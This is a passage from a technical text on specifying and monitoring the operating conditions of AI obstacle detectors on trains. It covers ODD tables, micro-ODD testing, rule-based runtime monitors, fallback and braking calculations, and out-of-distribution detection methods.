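$$\text{in scope} = (\text{speed} \le 60) \land (\text{visibility} \ge 2000) \land (\text{line} = \text{branch line})$$

The symbol $\land$ means "and", so the use is out of scope if any statement is false. But if a sensor can only narrow visibility to between 1,800 and 2,300 metres, the second statement is neither clearly true nor clearly false. The written scope needs a rule for such uncertain measurements, and the cautious rule is to treat them as breaches.

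The Workbench also compares ODDs with each other and with test data. After translating the image labels into ODD terms, it can draw a diagram of the overlap and the gaps. Engineers could see, for example, that the scope permits cyclists at a level crossing but the test pictures contain none. Software of this kind can find a missing category, but it can't check whether 2,000 metres was the right figure.

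### Testing the scope in small pieces

As the list of attributes grows, testing every combination soon becomes impossible. Eight attributes with five classes each give 390,625 (5⁸) combinations. *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes* (Schäfer and Cichon, 2025) therefore divides the ODD into small parts, called micro-ODDs, and tests one at a time.

They began with an easy case. In a simulation of the Munich North shunting yard, a locomotive had to leave track 155, run to track 112 and stop there, in sunshine, between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. They split the route into four scenarios, starting with a straight track and a signal and adding neighbouring tracks one by one. They used plain cubes as obstacles because any list of real objects would be incomplete. The cubes came in six sizes, with edges from 0.5 to 3 metres in half-metre steps. Each of the eight scenario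 variations needed seven runs, one for each cube size and one without a cube, for a total of 56.

The software under test was KaITrain, an open-source driving system from the same institute. It groups the points from a laser scanner into objects and checks whether any of them is in the train's path. The runs exposed four faults:

- KaITrain detected cubes smaller than two metres, but detection of larger ones flickered or failed under the default settings. A limit that stated only the smallest detectable object would have missed this.
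- It stopped for cubes on a neighbouring track. Its map had only 27 points for a 1.5-kilometre route, so it drew the curves badly. If the points are evenly spaced, a straight line between two of them strays by up to 1.4 metres from a curve with a radius of 300 metres.
- With no obstacle in the way, the locomotive ran past its destination, because nobody had programmed it to stop there.
- A status message gave the wrong signal setting even though the software had read the signal correctly. An auditor who searched the records for breaches would have been misled.

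KaITrain detects obstacles with conventional software, not a trained model, so these faults are weak evidence about AI detectors. The experiment is better evidence for the method, because it found four faults in about the easiest conditions a shunting yard can offer, without rain or darkness. Passing all 56 runs would still have proved nothing about performance in rain, and every further condition needs its own tests.

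Small parts also make the scope easier to write, because an operator can exclude the part that failed and keep the rest. After an analysis found weaknesses in inner-city areas, Fraunhofer's final report suggested that safety engineers might remove those areas from the ODD. An auditor can check such an exclusion only if someone has marked on the route plan where the inner city begins.

### Tasks, users and reliance

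Neither the vegetation survey nor the inattentive driver would breach any of the limits described so far. The fourth branch of the KIT taxonomy only partly helps, because it lists the duties involved in running a train but doesn't cover who else uses the pictures or how far the driver trusts the alerts.

In railway practice, application conditions cover these points. The framework comes from EN 50129, the European standard for safety-related electronic signalling systems, whose latest edition appeared in Britain as BSI's *Railway Application* (2026). It distinguishes a generic safety case, for a product that many railways may buy, from a specific one for a particular installation, and covers how one safety case depends on another. The supplier passes on anything the product can't guarantee, such as a clean lens, as an application condition. A camera that only advises the driver may fall outside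 a signalling standard, but its supplier can still use application conditions.

For the branch-line detector, the conditions might read as follows:

- **Task:** staff use the output only to warn the driver.
- **Users:** only drivers who have passed the detector course may switch on the alerts.
- **Reliance:** the driver watches the line throughout and brakes for any obstacle, whether or not an alert has sounded.

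Erskine and Milburn (2019) explain in *Digital Train Control* that such conditions usually end up in the railway's rule book, as human tasks that cover what the technology can't do. Britain's manual for train drivers was 948 pages long at the time, so a new sentence about a camera could easily go unread. They also point out that an autonomous system has to perform every function itself. If there is no longer a driver in the cab, each condition that depended on one needs a new solution.

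A condition can fail without anyone deliberately ignoring it. For example, the operator's project manager might accept the lens-cleaning rule, file the safety case and move to another job. If an outside firm cleans the trains under a contract that is older than the camera and doesn't mention it, the lens stays dirty even though everyone did the work they were given. A real example is the bulletin that the technicians at Fort Totten didn't know about.

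EN 50129 sets out what evidence a project needs but mostly leaves open who does the work. The operator therefore has to assign each condition to a post and ask someone else to check that the work is done. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) makes a similar point in its *Summary of learning* (2024), which calls assurance a vital part of safety management because it lets an organisation check how its planned controls work in practice.

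Sometimes there is no list of conditions to assign. A signalling system on the Cambrian Coast line in Wales lost safety-critical data, and the people running the railway didn't know anything was wrong, according to RAIB's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019). Network Rail's *Summary of RAIB Cambrian investigation* reports that the railway had accepted the server software without a generic product safety case, and that a rigorous one would probably have exposed the design's shortcomings. This was a fault in conventional software and wasn't caused by neglecting a condition, but an operator that accepts a product without a safety case also has no record of what the product depends on.

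### A worked scope for the branch-line detector

*Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) takes a useful rule from the car industry's safety standard: every safety requirement should have an identifier, a status, a clear scope and an owner. The table applies this rule to the running example with invented numbers, which a real supplier would have to derive from its own tests. Each owner is a post at the operator, so the duty remains when an employee retires.

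| No. | Attribute | Permitted range | Measuring source | Owner | Sign of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Line | Branch line, km 0.0 to 20.0 | Train positioning; roster | Rostering manager | A position or roster entry elsewhere with alerts on |
| 2 | Speed | 0 to 60 km/h | Speed sensor | Operations manager | A reading above 60 km/h, or a new line speed in the rules |
| 3 | Light | At least 2,000 lux | Light sensor at the cab | Control-room supervisor | Alerts still on at dusk |
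| 4 | Visibility | At least 2,000 m | Visibility sensor | Control-room supervisor | A lower or missing reading with alerts on |
| 5 | Rain and snow | Under 0.1 mm of rain an hour; no snow falling or lying | Rain gauge; driver's report | Control-room supervisor | Rain on the gauge, or a report of snow, with alerts on |
| 6 | Configuration | Listed camera, lens, mounting and software version | Serial numbers; workshop records | Workshop manager | A part or version that is not on the list |
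| 7 | Lens | Clean before each shift | Signed check; test picture | Depot supervisor | A missing signature or a blurred test picture |
| 8 | Plants between the rails | Up to 10 cm high | Monthly track inspection | Track manager | Taller plants, or no inspection for a month |
| 9 | Task | Warning the driver only | List of everyone who receives the output | Safety manager | A new recipient, such as the maintenance department |
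| 10 | Reliance | Driver watches the line and brakes without waiting for an alert | No sensor; cab rides, interviews and a review of the rules | Head of driver training | Drivers who brake only after alerts, or a rule that tells them to wait |

Onboard equipment can check some of these limits while the train is running, but office staff would notice several breaches first. They can see a transfer in the roster before the train leaves, and can spot a new task when someone requests access to the pictures, before anyone has used them.

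No sensor can measure compliance with limit 10. A camera could record where the driver looks, but not whether the driver would have braked without the alert. An instructor in the cab can judge this better, although drivers probably pay more attention with an instructor beside them. The operator has to look for a pattern over many trips, and it will recognise a breach later and with less certainty than it would recognise a wrong serial number.

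### Narrow or wide?

The car industry has often written narrow scopes, although a supplier could avoid many breaches by writing a wider one. *Defining OD and Specifying ODDs* (Shakeri, 2024) lists the conditions for Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which could take over driving only in heavy traffic at up to 60 km/h, on motorways with at least two lanes, visible lane markings and no tunnels. Heavy rain, heavy fog or a construction site triggered a request for the driver to take over.

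The scope should be narrow mainly because each added condition can require many more tests. Showing that a detector meets the 1 per cent target takes about 300 obstacles without a miss. If fog, dusk and snow can each cause different errors, each condition needs a separate set of 300 obstacles. Adding all three to clear daylight would raise the total from 300 to 1,200, and few operators could stage 300 realistic tests in fog.

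A narrow scope also has a drawback, because ordinary service keeps crossing its limits. If the branch-line train runs into the evening, it leaves the daylight limit 365 times a year. If the alerts fail to switch off one time in 100, they will be active out of scope on nearly four evenings a year. At the same failure rate, the twenty foggy mornings would cause one such case every five years. Staff may also lose patience with a detector that is so often unavailable and press for wider limits. According to Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Implications of transitioning through ODDs*, vehicles are expected to need larger ODDs as they move towards full autonomy.

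If the supplier adds dusk to the permitted conditions after only a handful of tests, running at dusk is no longer recorded as a breach, but the risk stays the same because the detector is no better in the dark. That is worse than a narrow scope that the train often runs outside, because nobody is looking for the problem any more.

Fraunhofer IESE's *ODD Change Management* also reports that engineers have no guidance on how much detail to include in an ODD. *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems* warns that with too little detail, analysts may miss foreseeable interactions, and with too much, they lose sight of which ones matter.

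The choice can differ from one limit to the next, depending on how easily someone can recognise a breach. A narrow limit on the line or the camera causes few problems, because trains rarely cross it and the records show when they do. Mist thickens gradually and a sensor may react late, so the supplier should test beyond the permitted range, for example down to 1,500 metres of visibility when the limit is 2,000. If the alerts then switch off a little late, the detector is still working in tested conditions. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues warn that changing an ODD later is slow and expensive, so this margin is worth including from the start.

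## Checking operating conditions on the running train

Staff can catch some breaches of the branch-line detector's scope before the train leaves, for example by reading the roster. But fog can form halfway through the trip, so equipment on the train has to keep comparing conditions with the written limits. The simplest option is a rule-based ODD monitor, a small conventional program that runs beside the AI system and contains no trained model. It is one kind of *runtime monitor*, a separate function that checks conditions, inputs or outputs during operation and can reject a result or trigger a fallback.

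### One cycle of the monitor

Suppose the monitor on the imagined train repeats these steps once a second:

1. It reads the train's position and speed, the visibility, light and rainfall, the condition of the camera, and the detector's serial and version numbers.
2. It checks the age of each reading. A visibility sensor that froze on a clear morning would otherwise report five kilometres all day. A missing or old reading counts as a breach.
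3. It compares each reading with its limit, after allowing for measurement error. If the visibility sensor can read up to 200 metres too high and the limit is 2,000 metres, the reading has to be at least 2,200.
4. It waits for three bad readings in a row before it raises an alarm. A wrong serial number needs no such wait, because it won't correct itself.
5. It switches off the detector's alerts and tells the driver to rely on eyesight alone.
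6. It turns the alerts back on only when the visibility reading has stayed above 2,500 metres for ten minutes.
7. It records the time, place, readings and result, even if nothing was wrong.

The wait in step 4 reduces false alarms. If one reading in 1,000 is wrongly low and the errors are independent, a monitor without the wait would raise 3.6 false alarms an hour. With the wait, a false alarm requires three wrong readings in a row, which would occur about once in 32 years of continuous running. The true rate would be higher because a raindrop on the sensor can spoil ten readings in a row. The wait also delays a genuine alarm by two seconds, during which the train travels 33 metres at 60 km/h or 89 metres at 160 km/h.

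Step 6 needs a higher threshold than step 3 because mist levels often fluctuate around one value. With a single threshold, the alerts could switch on and off every few seconds, and the driver might lose track of whether they were working.

### Limits that need no sensor

Sensors can fail, so where possible it is better to keep a train inside its ODD without relying on them. Gyllenhammar, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation*, present four generic strategies for keeping an automated road vehicle inside its ODD. Warg (2020) summarises them in *ESPLANADE*, the final report of the Swedish research project behind that work. The table gives examples and weak points of these strategies on the branch line.

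| Strategy | Example on the branch line | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| I. Build the limit into the system | A driverless version of the train never drives itself faster than 60 km/h | Works only for things the system controls |
| II. Check before the system takes over | Staff confirm the line, camera and software version before they switch on the alerts | Conditions can change after departure |
| III. Fix the limit in advance | The alerts go off at kilometre 20.0, and at a listed time before dusk | The map or the list can be out of date |
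| IV. Measure during the trip | Sensors track visibility and rain | A sensor can fail or react late |

The best strategy for a limit depends on who controls the condition. Warg illustrates the first strategy with a maximum speed of 60 km/h, which an automated vehicle can guarantee because it controls its own speed. On the branch-line train, the driver controls the speed, so the monitor has to measure it. Weather always needs the fourth strategy, but the second can reduce the number of exits. For example, the operator can leave the alerts off from the start if the morning forecast is for fog.

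### Why rules are easier to verify

A rule such as "visibility reading at least 2,200 metres" fits on one line of code, so an engineer can read it and test it just below the limit, just above it, and with the sensor unplugged. Ten such rules need a few dozen tests, plus some recorded sequences to check the waiting times. A few dozen tests can't cover a trained model. Even a black-and-white picture of 20 by 20 pixels has about 10¹²⁰ possible versions, and a correct answer for one proves little about another. If a neural network did the monitoring, the supplier would have to justify that network as well as the model it monitors.

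The monitor is itself safety software. In *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2024) describe integrating a runtime monitor into electric aircraft from the German manufacturer Volocopter. They note that the monitor has to be developed to strict aeronautical standards because the aircraft's safety depends on it working correctly.

Engineers are more likely to introduce mistakes when translating the written scope into rules than the system is when checking conditions against those rules. In *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems* (2024), Torens, Gupta and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) automated most of this translation. Their software turns a structured ODD into rules in RTLola, a formal language for monitoring streams of data. For a drone that had to fly between 20 and 50 metres above the ground,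 it produced rules that trigger alarms at those limits and warnings at 25 and 45 metres.

The drone's log, however, recorded altitude in millimetres above sea level. Somebody had to convert the unit, add the height of the airfield, and match each name in the ODD to a column in the log by hand. Without the conversion, the monitor would have raised an alarm on every reading, which would have made the error obvious. A similar error could be harder to notice on a British train. If its speedometer reports miles per hour, a reading of 60 would pass a 60 km/h limit, although the train is doing 97 km/h.

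### Flight tests with a person detector

The same institute has measured how much an ODD monitor can help. In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) used a six-rotor drone in place of an air taxi. A trained model searched the pictures from the drone's downward-facing camera for people on the landing site, because an air taxi would have to abort its landing if anyone was there.

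The ODD allowed altitudes from 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres per second, and camera angles within 10 degrees of vertical. The drone also had to stay inside four overlapping zones on an airfield. The researchers set these limits from the available training data and their engineering judgement. A separate small program checked each limit. A safety switch accepted the model's detections only if those programs found no breach and another monitor, which assessed the images themselves, detected no problem.

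The team flew the drone 12 times, once over the empty site and then 11 times over mannequins. On six of the flights, the team deliberately broke at least one limit, for example by taking the drone up to 80 metres, flying it at 15 metres per second or tilting its camera by 45 degrees. They then labelled 587 of the 6,993 recorded pictures by hand.

| Pictures | Precision (share of detections that were correct) | Recall (share of people found) |
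|---|---|---|
| Whole sample | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Only those within the ODD | 0.96 | 0.87 |

The gap is large, so monitoring altitude, speed and angle is clearly worthwhile. But most of the breaches were also large. A camera tilted by 45 degrees is far outside a limit of 10, and the experiment doesn't show how the model performs at 12 degrees or whether 10 was the right limit. *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* (Torens and Gupta, 2025), a poster on follow-on work, describes simulating rain, snow and fog to create scenarios at the edges of an ODD, which could help answer these questions.

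The monitor also didn't make the model better at finding people. It raised the scores by rejecting the difficult pictures, and the people in those pictures would still be on the landing site. In this design, the pilot had to look for them, and saw a warning light and a count of the pictures rejected in the last 30 seconds. Even within the ODD, the model missed 13 people in 100, which is 13 times the safe.trAIn project's target miss rate for obstacles on the track. The researchers had not yet connected the monitor to the autopilot, so the flights didn't test whether the drone could respond to a breach by itself.

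### What the rules miss

On the last flight, the researchers blurred the pictures by sticking three layers of transparent tape over the lens. The drone flew at 40 metres and 5 metres per second with the camera pointing straight down. This was within the limits on altitude, speed and angle, so checking those limits could not detect the blur. Only a measurement of the pictures themselves could identify the blurred ones.

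Dirt on a train's camera could have the same effect. *VALISENS* (2025), a project on sensors for automated road vehicles, found that a detector's average precision fell from 0.65 to 0.54 and then to 0.28 as the camera's condition worsened. A monitor therefore needs to track the camera's condition, but no simple instrument can measure it. VALISENS trained a classifier to recognise faults from camera images, which again raises the difficulty of verifying a trained model.

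*Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* (2026) grades cameras as healthy, degraded or critical, with thresholds at scores of 0.9 and 0.6. According to the paper, engineers have to recalibrate those thresholds for each type of vehicle, camera position and ODD. The method doesn't cover several faults that could occur on a train, including a wiper in front of the lens and a misaligned lens. Taking a test picture at the depot before each shift is a cruder method, but staff can compare the picture with a fixed target.

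Some operating conditions are easy to specify but hard to measure. Torens, Gupta and colleagues mention a cobbled road surface, which a sensor may not be able to tell from concrete. Engineers can sometimes define a general term using measurable ones. For example, they can define light rain by the size of the drops and the rate at which they fall. The researchers conclude that the AI function can't be used safely if no sensor can establish a condition. That is too strict for a train with a driver, who can report snow on the rails, although a report takes longer than a sensor reading and the driver may forget to make it.

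Rules based on position also depend on up-to-date data. In the Cambrian Coast failure of October 2017, four trains ran without receiving data on temporary speed restrictions. RAIB reported that one of them approached a level crossing at 80 km/h where the limit was 30 km/h. The data had failed to load when a signalling computer restarted the previous evening, but RAIB found that a display showed the restrictions as loaded. An ODD monitor could likewise treat a missing or outdated route map as current. It should compare the version stored on the train with the current one, and not rely on a status message from another computer.

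A monitor that uses the AI system's own camera can fail together with it. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating this kind of failure in an estimated 2.4 million Tesla cars. According to NHTSA, the system failed to detect that poor visibility had degraded the driving software and failed to warn the driver. The agency lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* reports that the conditions the camera-based system did not detect included glare and dust. NHTSA has moved from a preliminary evaluation to an engineering analysis, but it has not yet established a defect or ordered a recall.

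A separate visibility sensor would help the branch-line train only if it wasn't behind the same dirty windscreen as the camera. Sharing a computer can also be a weakness. The DLR drone ran its model and monitors on one onboard computer, and the researchers did not test independent hardware, which matters for certification.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that even with perfect sensors, an ODD monitor may not catch a model's failures within the permitted conditions. For example, if the detector misses a crouching person on a clear day, the operating conditions still satisfy every rule.

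### Choosing a fallback

After an alarm, a person or another system has to take over the detector's work. On the branch line this is easy because the driver is already watching the track. A driverless train has to slow down, drive on sight, hand over control or stop.

Slower running suits a system that still works but with reduced capability. In *Adaptive Operational Design Domain*, Mut, Sauter and colleagues suggest that a car with weakened brakes could calculate a narrower ODD, with a lower top speed or a longer gap to other traffic, and continue within it. *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (2020) describes a similar proposal by Colwell and colleagues, in which programs that monitor the system's health supply the data for such restrictions. Both are design proposals, so they are weak evidence about safety in service. Slower running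 also does not solve the problem if the supplier never trained the detector on snow, because the detector is as untested in snow at 30 km/h as at 60 km/h.

Driving on sight works only if someone or something reliable is watching the track, so a driverless train that has lost its detector needs a person to take over. Warg's report identifies three hazards in such a handover:

- In *mode confusion*, the person and the system disagree about which of them is driving.
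- In an *unfair transition*, one of them has to take control without being ready.
- If they get *stuck in transition*, the handover takes so long that driving suffers.

An attendant on a driverless train could easily face the second hazard. If the attendant is checking tickets in the third carriage and needs a minute to reach the cab, a train at 60 km/h travels a kilometre in that time.

A remote operator may be ready sooner, but remote driving also has limits. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that the automated system and the remote-driving system each need their own ODD, because a regulator might permit one in snowy hills and not the other. In fog, an operator who watches the train's camera picture sees no farther than the camera does. A tunnel without radio coverage would rule out remote driving. The remote operator also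 can't hear the line as a driver in the cab can. DIN's rail specification includes a worked example of remote driving that concentrates on acoustic conditions.

Stopping is the last resort, and it isn't always safe. A Stanford Center for Internet and Society article (2022) discusses a related dispute about cars and the *minimal risk condition*, the road term for the safe state a vehicle should reach when it can't continue. A car on a wide shoulder with its hazard lights on has clearly reached it, but it's harder to say whether a car stopped in a traffic lane has. A train has no shoulder to stop on, but signalling normally keeps following trains out of an occupied section, so stopping on the running line is less dangerous than stopping on a motorway.

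A stop can still be dangerous because of where the train comes to rest. Passengers in a tunnel have few ways out if there is smoke, and a train standing across a level crossing can block an ambulance. If help is slow to arrive, some passengers may force the doors and walk along the track. Suppose a train travelling at 60 km/h is 200 metres from a tunnel when it is ordered to stop. If the brakes take five seconds to act and then slow the train at 0.7 metres per second squared, it travels 282 metres and stops with its front 82 metres inside the tunnel. Braking earlier or running slowly through to the far end would be better.

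A system therefore needs more than one kind of safe state. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* proposes a hierarchy of them for different degrees of failure. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) cites research by Lee and colleagues in which the timing of the manoeuvre and how the vehicle stopped affected safety after a fault. Railways have an advantage here because their routes are fixed, so planners can list, kilometre by kilometre, where a train may stop.

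### Who may restore normal running

Torens, Jünger and colleagues ask whether a model that has left its ODD may be switched back on during the same operation. If it may not, one patch of mist makes the detector unavailable for the rest of the operation. If it is switched back on immediately, control can switch rapidly back and forth between the model and the fallback. They report that the ASTM International standard for this kind of aircraft architecture doesn't specify when or how to switch, so each designer has to decide.

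On the branch-line train, who restores the alerts could depend on why they stopped. After fog, the monitor can restore them itself once the readings have stayed above the higher threshold, provided the driver acknowledges the change. If the cause was a sensor failure or an unlisted part, the workshop manager should restore them after a test. If a driverless train has stopped for a reason nobody understands, the control-room supervisor should read the log before letting it continue. Staff on the train are under the most pressure to make up lost time, so they shouldn't make that decision alone.

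Everyone involved also has to know about the change. In January 2025, trains in south Wales exceeded temporary speed limits that applied across a whole area. The safety messages in RAIB's *Overspeeds in blanket speed restrictions, south Wales, 27 January 2025* (2025) stressed that signalling staff as well as drivers have to be told about such restrictions, and recommended reinforcing them with automatic radio broadcasts. Those were conventional trains, but a message that a detector is off, or on again, can also fail to reach everyone who needs it.

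### Why the exit has to be predicted

Even a well-chosen fallback can come too late on a faster line. Take a driverless train at 160 km/h, or 44.4 metres per second, whose safety case says that it can stop for any obstacle its detector finds. With the same five seconds for detection and reaction and the same braking as in the tunnel example, its stopping distance is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 222 + 1{,}410 \approx 1{,}630 \text{ metres}$$

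If fog cuts the visible distance to 300 metres, solving the same equation for speed gives the fastest the train may go:

$$v = -at + \sqrt{a^2t^2 + 2ad} = -3.5 + \sqrt{432.25} \approx 17.3 \text{ m/s} \approx 62 \text{ km/h}$$

Now suppose the monitor first detects the fog when the train reaches its edge. The train needs 44 seconds and 1,420 metres to slow from 160 to 62 km/h, and until then it is going too fast to stop within the visible distance. If a person is standing on the track 300 metres into the fog, the train covers 222 metres before the brakes act and hits the person at about 156 km/h. Correctly detecting the ODD exit has reduced the impact speed by only about 4 km/h.

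| Visible distance in the fog | Highest speed that allows a stop | How far before the fog a train at 160 km/h needs the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 32 km/h | 1,580 m |
| 300 m | 62 km/h | 1,420 m |
| 600 m | 92 km/h | 1,160 m |
| 1,000 m | 123 km/h | 800 m |

The deceleration of 0.7 metres per second squared is an assumption, and wet leaves on the rails could make it much lower. At half the assumed rate, the train needs about 3,040 metres to stop from 160 km/h, and the safe speed in the same fog falls to 46 km/h. Fraunhofer IKS found a similar problem for a car following another on a motorway. A gap that is safe in dry weather may become unsafe as soon as it rains, so the car must calculate whether its brakes are still sufficient and how long it will take to restore a safe gap.

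A human driver at 160 km/h can't stop within 300 metres either. Conventional trains can run fast in fog because signals or cab displays show the driver that no other train is in the way, and railways accept that the driver can't always stop in time to avoid hitting a trespasser. The calculation therefore limits the train's speed only if its safety case relies on the detector to prevent such collisions. It also matters much less on the branch line, where the train needs 282 metres to stop and the alerts go off while visibility is still around 2,000 metres.

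For the faster train, the monitor has to predict that the train will leave its operating conditions. French traffic rules require something similar of automated cars. According to DGITM (2022), a directorate of the French transport ministry, a car must prompt its driver to take over when it predicts that its conditions of use will probably end during the manoeuvre.

Exits that depend on place or time are the easiest to predict. Hunter notes that particular stretches of track require different ways of driving. If the train must slow to 62 km/h by the time it enters a tunnel, the monitor can start the slowdown 1,420 metres before the tunnel's mapped entrance. Dusk is almost as easy to predict because the operator can look up the time of sunset.

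A train needs information about fog from farther ahead than can be seen on board. The Conference of European Directors of Roads (CEDR) makes the same point about automated cars and considers advance information the main way road authorities currently help them. A railway could get this information from visibility sensors beside the track or from the train in front, but sensors ten kilometres apart could miss a fog bank two kilometres long.

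If visibility falls gradually, the monitor can use a warning limit, like the ones at 25 and 45 metres for the drone. Suppose the train is travelling at 160 km/h and visibility drops by 20 metres every second. Slowing to 62 km/h takes 44 seconds, during which visibility falls by 880 metres. The train therefore has to start slowing when visibility is 1,180 metres to reach 62 km/h by the time visibility is down to 300 metres. A faster drop requires an earlier warning, so the supplier needs records of how quickly fog forms on that line.

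Earlier warnings also cause more unnecessary slowdowns. Running ten kilometres at 62 instead of 160 km/h adds about six minutes, and an operator whose trains slow down for fog that never arrives will be tempted to relax the warning limit. The monitor's log can help the operator decide whether to do so, because it records how often the warnings were wrong and how often the train entered fog without a warning.

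## Recognising inputs the model was not trained for

Every reading that a rule-based monitor checks can be within limits while something unfamiliar lies on the track. *RailVQA* (2026), a benchmark for automatic train operation, includes a test case with a bicycle across the rails, in which an object detector built to find people and cars reports no objects in 20 successive frames. To catch this, a monitor would have to examine the picture itself or the numbers the model calculates from it.

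### Three sets that don't coincide

Dario and colleagues divide risky inputs into three groups. *ODD violations* come from conditions outside the ODD. *OOD threats* come from inside the ODD but are unlike the training data. *In-distribution errors* resemble the training data but still make this particular model fail.

Whether a model fails depends on the model as well as the input. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define the *model scope* as the set of inputs that a model answers correctly:

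$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

Here $x$ is the input, $f(x)$ is the model's answer and $\Omega(x)$ is the correct answer for the task. Unlike the agreed scope, the model scope cannot be written down in full, because that would require the correct answer for every possible picture. It also changes whenever the supplier retrains the model. The table shows how the three sets could differ on the imagined branch line.

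| Situation | Inside the ODD? | Like the training pictures? | Correct answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person stands on the track on a clear day | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A person crouches on the track, as in some training pictures | Yes | Yes | No |
| Frost has whitened the sleepers, and no training picture shows frost | Yes | No | Perhaps |
| The train runs at 70 km/h on a clear day | No | Yes | Yes |
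| A person stands 30 metres ahead in fog | No | No | Perhaps |

At 70 km/h the model may answer correctly and the train may still need more distance to stop than the safety case allows for.

How far a picture can differ from the training pictures before it counts as unfamiliar is also partly a matter of choice. Guérin and colleagues brightened small test photographs in steps, and a model's accuracy fell from 93.7 per cent on the originals to 80.4, 55.2 and 37.9 per cent. A monitor that rejects everything from the first step onwards discards many pictures that the model gets right, but if it accepts the first step, the model will be wrong on about one in five of those pictures.

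The same researchers simulated a perfect OOD monitor, which was easy because they had mixed the datasets themselves and knew the source of each picture. In at least half of the tests with new kinds of object, it caught less than 93 per cent of the model's errors. The remaining errors occurred on familiar pictures. In railway service the share caught could be far smaller, because unfamiliar pictures are rare. If one picture in 1,000 is unfamiliar and always causes an error, and the model also fails on 1 per cent of familiar pictures, a perfect OOD monitor would catch only about 9 per cent of all errors.

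### Limits on image properties

The simplest way to look for unfamiliar pictures is to measure a few properties of the whole image. Dario and colleagues used brightness, saturation (the strength of the colours), entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. They calculated these for every training picture and fitted a statistical distribution to each property. A new picture is treated as unfamiliar if any of its four values falls at the extremes of the distribution, for example in the outermost 1 per cent.

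Four limits that are each reasonable can together reject many ordinary pictures. If each limit excludes the lowest and highest 1 per cent of values for one property, and the properties vary independently, almost 8 per cent of familiar pictures fail at least one.

Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, distinguish two kinds of change. In a *covariate shift*, familiar things look different, for example because of the light or the weather. In a *semantic shift*, new kinds of object appear. Image properties such as brightness help detect covariate shifts but can miss semantic shifts. For example, a shopping trolley 200 metres away covers so few pixels that it hardly changes the brightness of the whole picture.

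### Distance from familiar features

Before calculating an answer, a trained model condenses each picture into a list of numbers called *features*, often about a thousand of them. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) uses the Mahalanobis distance, a standard statistical measure, to compare these features with those of the training pictures.

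For each class $c$, such as "person", the monitor stores the average features $\mu_c$ of the training pictures. It also stores a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, a table of how much the features usually vary and how far they vary together. If $\phi(x)$ stands for the features of a new picture, the (squared) distance to class $c$ is

$$d_c(x) = (\phi(x)-\mu_c)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\phi(x)-\mu_c)$$

The matrix gives a difference more weight if the feature normally varies little. If two uncorrelated features both average 10, with standard deviations of 1 and 4, then pictures with the values (14, 10) and (10, 14) are both four units from the average. Only the first is unusual, with a distance of 4²/1² = 16 compared with 4²/4² = 1 for the second.

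The monitor rejects a picture if it is too far from even the nearest class. In tests, researchers typically set the threshold so that 95 per cent of familiar pictures pass, then count how many unfamiliar ones also pass. Müller and Hein (2025) found in *Mahalanobis++* that this number depends heavily on the underlying model. On one set of unfamiliar photographs, 58.2 per cent passed with a model that was 87.1 per cent accurate on its normal task, but only 31.3 per cent passed with a model that was 84.5 per cent accurate. A supplier that installs a more accurate obstacle detector could therefore make the monitor less able to reject unfamiliar pictures.

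Müller and Hein traced much of the problem to the overall size of the features, which varied more than the method assumes. Plain pictures, such as entirely black ones, often passed because they produced small feature values. Scaling each picture's features to the same overall size before measuring the distance consistently improved detection across 44 models, but 18.4 per cent of the unfamiliar photographs still passed in the best result. A covered lens also produces a black picture, so a brightness limit is a simple addition to a distance monitor.

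### Boxes around internal values

A box monitor uses a range for each internal value instead of a distance. In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) run the training pictures through the trained model and record the values at a layer near the output. For each class, they store the minimum and maximum of each value, and these ranges together form a box. In operation, the monitor rejects the model's answer if any value falls outside the box for the class the model chose.

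In their worked example with two values, the box for one class runs from 0 to 0.04 for the first value and from 0.27 to 0.39 for the second. An input with the values (0.02, 0.35) passes, but (0.02, 0.45) fails because its second value is too high. Checking takes little time because the monitor only compares numbers.

A value outside the box reliably differs from everything in the training set, but a value inside may also be unlike the training data. In the example, the corner (0.04, 0.39) is inside the box, although no training input came close to it. Henzinger and colleagues reduce such empty space by grouping the training inputs and drawing several smaller boxes. Leaving out training pictures that the model gets wrong also helps. When Guérin and colleagues did this, the average share of errors caught rose from 75 to 77 per cent without more false alarms among the rejections.

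Many researchers call distance and box methods out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors, but Dario and colleagues classify them as monitors of the model scope because they use values from inside the model. An alarm may mean that the picture is unusual or that the model has misread an ordinary one. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a more specific monitor, which rejects an answer if the internal features the model has been shown to rely on are missing, even if the picture looks valid and the model is confident.

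### PROWL, a monitor for unknown objects

Distance and box monitors need access to the model's internal values, which a supplier may not give an operator. Keser and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating features with a separate *foundation model*, a general-purpose model trained on a very large collection of pictures. In their tests, their method identified unfamiliar road scenes better than existing methods.

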